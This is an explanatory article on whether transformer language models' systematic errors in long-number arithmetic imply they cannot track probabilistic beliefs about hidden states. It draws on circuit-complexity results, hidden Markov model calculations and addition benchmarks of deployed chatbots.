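# Arithmetic errors and reasoning about hidden states in transformer language models

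## The question, and what a belief about a hidden state is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, most of which use a design called the transformer. Their abilities are uneven. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that the generation of models that won medals at international mathematics competitions often failed to add two long numbers, and that the wrong answers followed regular patterns. Some people conclude from such failures that a system that cannot multiply reliably cannot keep reliable probabilities about things it does not see, such as the cards in an opponent's hand. Whether that follows depends on how much the two tasks have in common.

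### How a transformer produces an answer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, and other words less. A program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. Repeating this produces sentences.

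Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to Bie and colleagues, GPT-5 splits digits into groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while Gemma 3 makes each digit a separate token.

Inside the network, each token becomes a list of numbers, called activations, which passes upward through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for each token, using the lists from the layer below at that position and all earlier positions. A mechanism called attention selects which earlier positions matter. At the top, the network converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a hard question gets as many successive steps of computation per token as an easy one.

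Each layer's computation depends on the network's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. During training, the network predicts the next token of an existing text, and a program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Llama was trained this way on more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers usually then train the network further on instructions, human preferences and problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and logic puzzles.

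A model can answer a question at once or after written working, called a chain of thought, and for arithmetic the difference is large. When a model adds two forty-digit numbers and answers at once, it has to produce the leading digit first, even though in the worst case that digit depends on a carry from the rightmost column. A model that first works through the columns one by one can write down each carry. The written tokens then re-enter the network at the first layer, so every layer can use them. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes this as recasting a deep representation as output tokens. The number of successive steps then grows with the length of the working.

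### Exact and approximate computation

Long multiplication is an exact computation, so an answer with one wrong digit is wrong. In *Math is hard*, a post from October 2023, Gary Marcus gives the example of 47323 × 19223, which is 909,690,029, with "no partial credit for coming close". The chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. If a procedure has twenty steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole answer has only about an 82% chance of being right.

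An error in an approximate computation can be small. For example, a forecast of 19 degrees is good if the day reaches 20. Multiplying by an irrational number such as pi falls somewhere between exact and approximate computation. The digits of the product never end, so no answer can list them all, but computing the first thirty is an exact task.

As with the forecast, a small error in a probability usually matters little. A poker player who puts the chance of a bluff at 0.53 when the evidence supports 0.56 will usually make the same decision, and when the difference does change the decision, the two options were close in value.

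### One belief, updated three times

A hidden state is a fact about the world that an observer cannot see and has to infer. The observer's belief is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, given everything observed so far. The observer updates this belief with Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each state by the probability of the new observation in that state, then dividing each product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

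Suppose a process has two hidden states. At each step it keeps its state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches, then emits a signal, either "a" or "b". The signal is "a" with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2. This is a hidden Markov model. An observer knows these probabilities but not the state, initially assigns each state probability 0.5, and sees "a", "a", "b".

Each signal calls for two operations. The observer first allows for a possible switch, then weighs the signal by Bayes' rule.

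| | First signal: a | Second signal: a | Third signal: b |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, allowing for a switch | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 | 0.9 × 0.919 + 0.1 × 0.081 = 0.835 |
| State 2, allowing for a switch | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 | 0.1 × 0.919 + 0.9 × 0.081 = 0.165 |
| State 1 times the chance of the signal | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 | 0.835 × 0.2 = 0.167 |
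| State 2 times the chance of the signal | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052 | 0.165 × 0.8 = 0.132 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.644 | 0.299 |
| New belief in state 1 | 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.592 ÷ 0.644 = 0.919 | 0.167 ÷ 0.299 = 0.559 |

The belief in state 1 rises to 0.80, then to about 0.92, and falls to about 0.56 after a single "b". A lecture on hidden Markov models from UT Austin applies the same calculation to rain and umbrellas.

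Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give the general formula, which textbooks call the forward algorithm:

α_t(s) = E(o_t | s) · Σ_s′ T(s | s′) α_{t−1}(s′) ÷ (the same expression summed over all states s)

Here α_t(s) is the belief in state s after the signal at time t, E(o_t | s) is the probability of that signal in state s, and T(s | s′) is the probability of moving from state s′ to state s. With two states, updating the belief after each signal takes six multiplications, a few additions and a division. The number of multiplications rises to thirty with five states.

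Each multiplication is easy, and two or three digits of precision are plenty. The difficulty is that every update starts from the result of the one before. Suppose the observer rounds 0.919 to 0.9 after the second signal. The third belief is then 0.53 instead of 0.56, so the error has grown slightly. If the next signal is "a", the belief becomes 0.82 instead of 0.83, and the error shrinks. When someone adds two numbers and misses a carry, by contrast, later columns do not correct the wrong digit.

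An observer can also use a belief about the hidden state to predict the next token. After a, a, b, the observer carries the belief of 0.56 forward one step and gets a probability of about 0.53 that the next signal is "a". The Bayes-optimal predictor does this with the true probabilities every time, and no other predictor can do better on average. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the predictor that follows Bayes' rule also has the lowest average penalty under the usual training objective for next-token prediction. Their theorem does not depend on the kind of network, so it leaves open whether a particular network can represent that predictor or would learn it.

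Predicting the signals takes more work than producing them. The process produces each signal from only its current state and a random draw. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) points out that an observer has two separate jobs, learning the rules of the process and working out its current state from limited observations. The table above shows only the second job, for an observer who already knows the rules.

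### Hidden states that stay fixed and hidden states that move

In Texas hold'em poker, each player receives two private cards at the start of a hand and keeps them until it ends, so an opponent's cards are a fixed hidden state. The weather in the umbrella example is a hidden state that changes over time. In lecture notes for an introductory AI course, Gao likewise distinguishes reasoning in a static world from reasoning in a changing one. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "belief accumulation" when the state is fixed and "belief transport" when it changes, and they treat these as separate abilities that a network may or may not have.

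If the two-state process never switched, each "a" would multiply the odds on state 1 by four and each "b" would divide them by four. The signals a, a, b would then give beliefs of 0.80, 0.94 and 0.80, and only the count of each signal would matter. With switching, the order matters too. The sequence a, a, b ends at 0.56, while b, a, a ends at 0.84, because recent signals are better evidence of the present state than old ones.

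Tracking a fixed state thus takes only a running tally, but mistakes last longer. If an observer misjudges the first signal, the error stays in the odds to the end, whereas it would gradually fade if the state could switch. The worst mistake is to round a small probability down to zero. When the state is fixed, no later evidence can raise that probability again, since zero times anything is zero.

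In poker, unlike in the two-state example, the player isn't told how probable the evidence is under each hidden state. A player who has seen only their own two cards faces 1,225 possible pairs in an opponent's hand. They have to use their knowledge of how people play to estimate the probability that this opponent would raise with each pair, and a bad estimate can distort their conclusion more than a multiplication error.

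### The inference, step by step

Written out, the argument from arithmetic to beliefs has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Language models make systematic errors in arithmetic on long numbers.
2. The cause is a general limit of systems that learn by predicting the next token, and has nothing specially to do with digits.
3. Belief tracking needs the same kind of computation as the arithmetic that goes wrong.
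4. Therefore language models cannot track beliefs reliably.

The poker programmer Elliott Clark came closest to stating all of it in *Poker Tournament for LLMs*, a Hacker News discussion that the user SweetSoftPillow opened. Strong players reason about a "range", the set of hands a player might hold, which is a belief in the sense above. Another participant had suggested that the basic operations of a neural network suit this work well. Clark replied that models trained on text are "horrible at multiplication" and invited readers to have one multiply an awkward number by e or pi. Clark also argued that poker has far too many possible situations for a network to explore. The objection was to training on web text, and Clark expects models that use attention to be essential for games with hidden information, provided that they learn from something else.

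For the multiplication failures, Clark cited a University of Chicago article about research by Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and colleagues. The researchers traced failures at four-digit multiplication to "long-range dependencies", meaning intermediate results that a network must store and use later. According to the article, this problem appears throughout language modelling. That gives some support for a general limit, which would plausibly affect belief tracking too, because each belief is an intermediate result for the next. But the same researchers overcame the failure in a small transformer by changing how they trained it, which weakens that support.

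Marcus, a longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone, supplies the first two premises and a broader conclusion. In the 2023 post, he examined MathGLM, a model with 2 billion weights that its developers had trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It solved 85 per cent of five-digit multiplications and a smaller share as the numbers grew. Marcus concluded that it had never learned the multiplication algorithm and that people should "never trust pure LLMs", though some hybrid might work. A year later, in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, he made a general argument about formal reasoning, citing failures in multiplication and planning, illegal chess moves, and word problems that models answered differently when the names changed. He argued that nobody can build reliable agents on such a foundation and called for combining neural networks with symbolic programs. Neither post discusses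 hidden states or probabilities, so anyone applying the argument to beliefs has to supply the third premise.

Bie and colleagues are more cautious. After showing that most of the errors they studied were misaligned numbers or botched carries, they ask whether language models are the wrong tool for problems with a single correct answer. They then add: "Or perhaps even 'soft' probabilistic reasoning is too much to expect in complex settings." They raise this as a possibility, and their experiments tested only addition. They also note that a transformer can in principle add exactly, which implies that the errors come from what the model learns in training.

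In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer a serious alternative to the second premise. They propose that mistakes on long repetitive tasks occur because small inaccuracies in attention add up over a long input until one of them pushes the output to a wrong token. They reject the view that these mistakes reveal a collapse of reasoning or an inability to combine simple functions. If they are right, the failures have a milder cause, but hardly one confined to digits, since a long record of signals is also a long input. The question is then whether small inaccuracies harm a probability as much as a sum.

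Refuting the inference would not show that models track hidden states well, either. Mozer and colleagues doubt that they do, and they don't mention arithmetic. They argue that each update of a state has to happen in a higher layer than the previous update, so a long series of updates can run out of layers. Their example is a guessing game in which the fast version of Gemini 3 was supposed to have a number between 1 and 100 in mind. It replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, but no number is both lower than 41 and higher than 70.

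## What the mathematics says a transformer can compute

Mozer and colleagues warn that a long series of updates can run out of layers. This is a claim about depth, which complexity theorists have studied for decades. Theorists model a computation as a circuit, a network of logic gates that each take in some bits (zeros and ones) and output one bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so the depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another.

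TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is, and whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and a gate can have any number of inputs. In NC1, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of levels, but each gate takes only a few inputs and there are no majority gates. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0.

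### Why one forward pass stays within TC0

A transformer has the same number of layers for a short text as for a long one. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe how theorists use this fact in a proof. They build a small circuit for each operation inside a layer and then join the circuits of successive layers. If each layer needs only constant depth, so does any fixed number of layers. The circuits include majority gates because attention averages over many positions, which requires adding many numbers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the original theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). The depth of their circuit is 3 plus a fixed multiple of the number of layers.

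The proof assumes that the number of bits used for each value inside the network is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, consider this realistic, since 32 bits is on that scale for an input of 100,000 tokens. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that the theorem still holds when the number of bits grows as a power of the input's length, so even that much precision would not take a transformer outside the class.

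If the number of bits of precision is constant, transformers fall into a smaller class, AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. A circuit in AC0 cannot even decide whether most of its inputs are 1.

### Arithmetic lies inside

A circuit can find all the carries in a long addition at once, even though a carry can pass through many columns. A carry enters a column exactly when the digits in some column to its right sum to 10 or more and the digits in every column in between sum to 9. A circuit can check this for every pair of columns in parallel. Two forty-digit numbers have 780 pairs of columns. Longer numbers need more gates but no more depth.

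Long multiplication produces many shifted rows and then adds them. Adding many numbers involves counting, so it needs majority gates, but it still takes only constant depth. According to Chiang, TC0 contains the sum and product of many whole numbers, and division with the remainder dropped. It also contains square roots and exponentials, which a circuit can compute from the first terms of a series to at least as many bits as the input has. That covers Elliott Clark's challenge to multiply an awkward number by e, at least for any fixed number of digits.

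The theorems above place transformers inside TC0, but they leave open whether a transformer can compute any given function in TC0. Feng and colleagues answered this question for addition and multiplication by constructing transformers that perform them. They split numbers into tokens of a few digits, as current models do, and assumed logarithmic precision. They proved that a transformer of constant size can add two or more numbers of any length. For multiplication, the number of layers is also constant, but the width (the length of each list of activations) grows with the square of the number of digits.

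So a wrong sum from a language model does not show that transformers cannot express addition. The conclusion is a little weaker for multiplication, because a real model has a fixed width and the construction eventually needs a larger one. However, the theorem shows only that this larger width is sufficient, so a smaller one might also work.

Low precision is a more serious qualification. Developers often run models with only 4 or 8 bits per number to save memory. Feng and colleagues modelled this as constant precision and proved that such a transformer can still add two numbers if its width grows with the square of their length. Width that grows as any fixed power of the input's length is not enough for adding many numbers or multiplying, because a network that could do either could also compute majority. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, lower precision likewise did little harm to adding two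 numbers and much more to the harder tasks.

Both 4 and 32 are fixed numbers, so the line between constant and logarithmic precision is an idealisation. The theorem describes how the required width grows, but not the length at which a 4-bit model should start to fail. Low precision limits state tracking as well as arithmetic, because AC0 also excludes one of the simplest state-tracking problems, working out whether a light is on after a long series of flips of its switch.

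### Tracking swaps lies outside, if TC0 and NC1 differ

The light switch problem is easy with logarithmic precision, because only the number of flips matters and majority gates can count. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) discuss a harder case in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. A text describes a series of swaps among five balls, and the reader has to work out where one of them ends up. The hidden state is the arrangement of the balls. The reader knows the starting arrangement and every swap, so the problem involves no probabilities.

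The order of the swaps matters. Suppose a ball is in position 1. If someone swaps the contents of positions 1 and 3, and then those of positions 3 and 5, the ball ends in position 5. The same swaps in reverse order leave it in position 3.

Order also matters with four balls, but that problem is in TC0 because a circuit can break the rearrangements of up to four objects into stages that amount to counting. Five is the smallest number of objects for which no such breakdown exists. Mathematicians call the 120 rearrangements of five objects S5, and computing the combined effect of a sequence of them is the S5 word problem.

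In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that this problem is NC1-complete, meaning that it belongs to NC1 and any other problem in NC1 can easily be translated into it. A constant-depth solution to the S5 word problem would therefore give constant-depth solutions to everything in NC1, making the two classes the same. Logarithmic depth is enough to solve the problem because a circuit can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps.

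Merrill and colleagues show that following a chess game is also NC1-complete when the record gives only the starting and ending square of each move. The same limit applies to evaluating computer code and tracking who has what in a long story, at least in the worst case.

This result undercuts the third premise of the inference from arithmetic to beliefs, that belief tracking needs the same kind of computation as the arithmetic that goes wrong. A single forward pass can in principle do the arithmetic, but it almost certainly can't do some kinds of tracking. Someone who predicts that models will fail to track five balls because they multiply badly would be right about the failure, but bad multiplication doesn't explain it.

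The word "almost" is needed because there is no known proof that TC0 and NC1 differ. In 2024, Merrill and colleagues noted that no problem solvable in polynomial time was known to lie outside TC0. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open whether TC0 contains all such problems. A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would have settled that question, so whether they differ was also open.

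Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs in November 2026 that VP and VNP differ. This is a major result, but it concerns how many addition and multiplication gates a circuit needs to compute a quantity called the permanent. It does not separate TC0 from NC1.

### Beliefs as products of matrices

The five balls involve no uncertainty once the reader knows the start and the swaps. For a hidden Markov model, where chance enters both the moves and the signals, the corresponding calculation is a product of matrices. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, use this form. Each possible signal o has a matrix A(o). The entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from state s′ to state s, times the probability of signal o in state s. Starting from a belief b_0, the belief after n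 signals is

b_n = A(o_n) ··· A(o_2) A(o_1) b_0 ÷ (the sum of the entries of that product)

In the two-state process of the previous section, the matrix for "a" has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18), and the matrix for "b" has the rows (0.18, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.72). Applying the matrices for a, a and b in turn to the initial belief (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.0538, 0.0424). Dividing by the sum, 0.0962, gives 0.559 for state 1, as before. The observer in the earlier table divided after every signal, but dividing once at the end gives the same answer.

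If the hidden state never changes, as with an opponent's cards in a hand of poker, the matrices are diagonal. Computing the belief then takes only a product of probabilities for each possible state, followed by a division. Both operations are in TC0. Given good estimates of how probable each action is with each set of cards, combining them is therefore no harder for a circuit than multiplication.

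When the hidden state changes, a transformer can use the fact that grouping the factors of a matrix product differently doesn't change the result. Hu and colleagues construct a network whose first layer multiplies neighbouring matrices. The second layer multiplies those products, and each further layer doubles the number of signals a position takes into account. They prove two theorems about this construction.

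If the hidden state changes by a fixed rule, a network reading T signals needs log₂ T layers, rounded up, and logarithmic precision. Its error shrinks as a power of 1/T. For example, a process with five hidden states and a thousand signals needs ten layers and lists of 56 activations.

If the state moves at random, the products become extremely small. In the example, the sum of the entries is 0.0962 after three signals and roughly halves with each further signal. A network that rounded such numbers to zero would lose the belief. For this case, Hu and colleagues allow the network about T bits per number and add a stage of about log T layers for the final division. The error is then exponentially small. They also assume that every transition and every signal has at least some fixed probability.

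No real network has a thousand bits per number, but the theorem shows that this precision is sufficient, not that it is necessary. An observer who rescales the belief after every signal, as in the earlier table, avoids the tiny numbers.

A machine that follows fixed rules, such as the one that tracks the five balls, is a special case of a hidden Markov model. Hu and colleagues therefore point out that no constant-depth transformer with logarithmic precision and polynomial width can approximate every hidden Markov model with an error that shrinks as a power of 1/T, unless TC0 and NC1 are equal.

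Two digits of precision are usually enough for a belief, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, even a rough belief can be too hard for a transformer to compute. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under this assumption, there is a hidden Markov model that no transformer of any fixed size can approximate arbitrarily well, even with an error measure that ignores discrepancies of up to about 1% in each probability. The paper builds this model from a version of the cups-and-ball game, where a player follows a ball under a cup through a series of swaps. A player who loses track of the ball looks under the wrong cup, and that error is too large for rounding to hide.

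The theorem shows that one such process exists, but most processes are easier to predict. Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, prove that a short window of recent signals is enough to predict the next one when signals are informative. They measure informativeness with a number γ, such that if two beliefs about the hidden state differ by some amount, the signal probabilities they imply must differ by at least γ times that amount. Their proof also assumes that the transition probabilities have a simple structure, of rank d. Under these assumptions, a window whose length is proportional to γ⁻⁴ log(d/ε) is enough to predict the next signal with an average error of at most ε.

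In the two-state process, γ is 0.6 and γ⁻⁴ is about 8. If the signal "a" had probability 0.55 in state 1 and 0.45 in state 2, γ would be 0.1 and γ⁻⁴ would be 10,000, so the guarantee weakens quickly as signals become less informative. For the cups and ball, γ is zero because announcing which cups changed places gives no information about where the ball is, so the two results are compatible.

Hao and colleagues also construct a transformer that estimates the unknown process from example sequences and then predicts a new sequence. The number of layers depends on the window length and the required accuracy, but not on the length of the whole record.

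### How errors fade

A window of recent signals can be enough only if older signals stop mattering, in which case older mistakes stop mattering too. Suppose two observers of the two-state process see the same signals, but one made a mistake earlier. Allowing for a switch changes a belief b that the process is in state 1 to 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b. This step therefore shrinks the gap between the two observers' beliefs to 0.8 of its previous size.

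This factor is the second eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. In a two-state process with equal switching probabilities, it is 1 minus twice the probability of a switch. With a factor of 0.8, about 11% of the error (0.8¹⁰) remains after ten steps. A process that switches only once in 200 steps on average mixes slowly. Its eigenvalue is 0.99, so about 90% of the error remains after ten steps and 37% after a hundred.

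This analysis does not yet include the signals, and updating on a signal by Bayes' rule can enlarge an error again. If the two beliefs are 0.99 and 0.98 and the next signal is "b", they become 0.961 and 0.925, so the gap grows from 0.01 to almost 0.04.

The comparison is clearer in odds. The observers started with odds of 99 to 1 and 49 to 1, and the signal divided both by four, so one observer's odds are still about twice the other's. Weighing a signal never changes this ratio, but allowing for a switch always brings it closer to 1 and shrinks its logarithm by at least 20%. By this measure, an old error in the two-state process shrinks toward zero whatever the signals are.

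A network would more plausibly make a small new error at every step than one large error at the start. If each new error changes the logarithm of the odds by at most e, and the eigenvalue is 0.8, the total error never exceeds e ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5e, however long the record. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, the limit is 100e. The small inaccuracies that Raju and Netrapalli blame for mistakes on long tasks therefore cannot add up to much when the influence of earlier states fades quickly, but they can when the state is fixed. A mistake about one swap of the five balls also stays in the answer until new information reveals where the balls are.

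A wrong carry, by contrast, makes the sum permanently wrong. The sum of 2,748 and 1,356 is 4,104, but someone who forgets to carry the 1 from the units column gets 4,094. However many columns they add on the left, the result stays ten too small. The error passes through a column to the next only if the digits there sum to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. Later columns therefore soon come out right again, but the answer is still wrong because an exact answer needs every digit to be correct.

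### The minimum of the training objective

What a network could compute matters only if training leads it there. A small calculation shows why the Bayes-optimal predictor minimises the next-token objective, as Agarwal and colleagues proved. For each token, the training objective charges the network the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after some history the true probability of "a" is p, and the network gives it q. The average charge is

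−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Setting the slope to zero gives q = p. After the signals a, a, b, for example, p is about 0.53. A network that outputs 0.53 has an average loss of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), while an overconfident network that outputs 0.9 has an average loss of 1.14. For more than two possible tokens, the extra loss is the sum of p log(p/q) over the tokens, which is zero when the network gives every token its true probability and positive otherwise.

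The true probability depends on the belief about the hidden state, so training rewards good beliefs even though the network never receives the hidden state.

The theorem does not guarantee that a single forward pass can represent the best predictor. If TC0 and NC1 differ, it cannot do so for the swapped-balls task.

Tracking the hidden state can also reduce the loss very little. Hu and colleagues describe a process that rarely reveals its hidden state and otherwise emits uninformative signals. Suppose one token in a hundred reveals which of five equally likely states the process is in. A model that tracks the state perfectly lowers its loss by about 2.3 bits on that token and not at all on the others, an average of 0.023 bits per token. The training signal is therefore weak, even though the minimum of the loss is exactly where the theorem predicts.

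The argument also applies to arithmetic. If the training text contains correct sums, the ideal predictor completes them correctly. Trained models still make arithmetic errors, so the fact that Bayesian beliefs minimise the objective is weak evidence that a trained model has them.

### Depth, and what written working adds

Mozer and colleagues extend their argument about depth beyond the guessing game. They say that a transformer may reach a conclusion in a high layer, where the lower layers can't use it when processing later tokens. In one of their examples, a man takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Gemini 2.5 Flash first took this to be a river bank and recommended footwear for fishing. Asked whether the man would find a cash machine there, it said this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often, but they attribute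 it to the transformer's design. They also argue that running the same layers repeatedly does not let a model track a state indefinitely, because each new state still has to lie above the last.

The theorems on logarithmic depth weaken this argument. Thirty layers, which is not many for a large model, are enough in the construction by Hu and colleagues to combine about a billion signals. At the lengths of real texts, a transformer may therefore fail to track a small hidden state for reasons other than a lack of layers. Mozer and colleagues cite similar theorems and reply that these show only that a solution exists, which training may not find. That reply is fair, but it changes the claim from one about what transformers can express to one about what they learn.

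Written working also removes the limit on depth. A model that follows the five balls can write down their arrangement after each swap, so each forward pass only has to apply one swap to the arrangement already in the text. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer stays within TC0 if the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length, transformers with an idealised form of attention can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include the S5 word problem and updating a belief to any reasonable precision. A model that writes down a rounded belief after each signal introduces a small error every time, but those errors stay bounded if the influence of earlier beliefs fades as the process continues.

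Mozer and colleagues accept that letting a model write out its working is effective, but call it a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically. They would prefer networks that pass their state from one step to the next internally. Their objection concerns efficiency and design, and doesn't change what a model with written working can compute.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary gradient-based training can teach a single-layer transformer to solve NC1-complete tracking problems step by step. For rearrangements like those of the five balls, the trained network can handle only problems up to a constant factor longer than its training examples, because many different rearrangements send an object to the same place, which makes it harder for attention to pick out the relevant step.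 The paper also proves that the network can extend its range by training on its own written solutions, roughly doubling the length it can handle in each round. These proofs cover a simplified network on an artificial task in which the text states every update, so we can infer little from them about whether a chatbot would learn to track a belief from ordinary writing.

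## Tests of arithmetic on deployed models

Researchers have tested how well deployed chatbots add and multiply. The results depend on the year, the length of the numbers and how much working the model can write before answering.

### Ten thousand additions

Bie and colleagues at Google chose addition because success is easy to measure and everyone knows what a competent system should do. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers with that many digits. They gave the resulting 10,000 problems to six models: Gemma 3 27B, Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the Flash and Pro versions of Gemini 2.5. They also tested a seventh system, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. The prompt asked for the sum and added "Write just the answer." They also tried other prompts, but none significantly improved accuracy.

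The marking was lenient. A program removed commas from the reply and picked out the string of digits closest to the true sum. The reply counted as correct if that string matched the sum exactly, even if the model first gave the right sum and then gave a different one.

All the models that worked without code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, though they sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Most of them already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Across all the systems, Bie and colleagues counted 17,971 answers with one or both of two common errors, so at least a quarter of the 70,000 answers were wrong.

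Several of these models can write hidden working before they reply, and an instruction to write just the answer may affect only the visible reply. Bie and colleagues do not report how much hidden working the models were allowed or used. Their results therefore do not show how well the models add with no working or with plenty of it.

One common error is misalignment, in which one number is shifted sideways relative to the other, as if written in the wrong columns for addition on paper. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456, which is 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues compared each wrong answer with the sums for shifts of up to ten places in either direction, and recorded a misalignment if at least the first six digits matched. They estimated that a random answer would pass this check about 0.002% of the time.

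The other common error occurs at a close carry, a column that sums to 9 or 10. In 324 + 415, the units sum to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 739. A model that carries anyway writes 4 as the tens digit instead of 3. In 324 + 416, the units sum to 10, and a model that misses the carry writes 3 instead of 4. Mistakes in other columns were much rarer.

Misaligned numbers and carry errors together accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's, 77.5% of GPT-4o's, 62.9% of GPT-5's, 60.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 55.6% of Gemma 3's. Most of Claude's mistakes were carry errors, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments. A carry error usually leaves most of the digits correct, but a misalignment can make nearly all of them wrong. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long.

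GPT-5 did better when the numbers' digit count was a multiple of three. It splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so a nine-digit number becomes three full tokens, but a ten-digit number ends with a single-digit token. Adding two single-digit tokens produces a carry when the sum reaches 10, rather than 1,000 as with full tokens. Bie and colleagues suggest that this mixture of token sizes makes numbers harder to align.

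Results for the other models support this. Misalignments rose and fell with the same period of three in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to use three-digit tokens, but not in the Gemini and Gemma models, which use single-digit tokens. GPT-4o and Claude most often misaligned numbers by three places, and Gemini and Gemma nearly always by one, which in each case is the width of one token. The models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, however, so three-digit tokens may help as long as every token holds three digits.

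Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, had earlier found that on problems with mismatched lengths, a GPT model always got the first three digits of the answer right and the fourth wrong. The second token of the answer begins at the fourth digit. They also found no clear link between accuracy and the number of carries in a problem. This is compatible with the later finding about close carries, because most carries are not close. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 10 or more, but only 9 sum to exactly 10.

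These patterns bear on the second premise of the inference from arithmetic to beliefs, which is that the errors are not specific to digits. Carries and token boundaries inside numbers are specific to arithmetic, and updating a belief to two-digit precision hardly involves them. Misalignment is more worrying, because a model that loses its place in a long row of similar digits might also lose its place in a long record of similar signals.

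### Two laws of error

For close carries, Bie and colleagues propose that a model fails at each one with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets all n close carries in a sum right is then

(1 − p)^n

If p is 0.01 and n is 15, this is about 86%. Roughly one column in five is a close carry, so a sum with 15 of them typically has about 75 digits.

They tested the law on problems with exactly 15 close carries, excluding answers that were wrong for any other reason. For each model, they set p to match the observed error rate and then looked at where the first error occurred. Under the law, the probability that exactly i close carries succeed before the first error is p(1 − p)^i. The observed counts were often near this prediction, especially for Gemma 3. Several models made fewer errors at the last close carry than the law predicts, which is consistent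 with their better accuracy on the lowest digits.

Raju and Netrapalli reject a law of independent errors for the tasks they studied. They sent about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with hidden reasoning switched on. Four of their eight tasks were plain addition, addition by a prescribed procedure, addition of binary numbers, and multiplication of 7,869 by a longer number. The other four were reversing a list, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, picking the items with the largest sum from a list without taking two neighbours, and carrying out a chain of small calculations. Each step of the chain multiplies the current number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from another, with all values staying between −9 and 9.

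Raju and Netrapalli base their formula on the idea that small inaccuracies in attention add up to a discrepancy in the network's final activations. The network still picks the right token as long as this discrepancy stays below a threshold. They assume that the largest discrepancy in an answer follows a bell curve, and that its typical size grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The accuracy is the probability that this largest discrepancy stays below the threshold.

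The formula has two parameters that depend on the model and the prompt. One, r, measures the noise relative to the threshold. The other, q, is the number of directions in which the activations can plausibly go wrong, which should be small because only a few wrong tokens compete with the right one. In general the formula needs a special function, the incomplete gamma function, but for q = 2 it simplifies to

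accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

DeepSeek R1's results on plain addition gave r = 0.0039 and q = 2.3, which is close to this case. The table compares the simplified formula, using that r, with a law that assumes each digit's errors are independent and gives the same accuracy at 16 digits.

| Digits in each number | Accumulated noise | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 80% |
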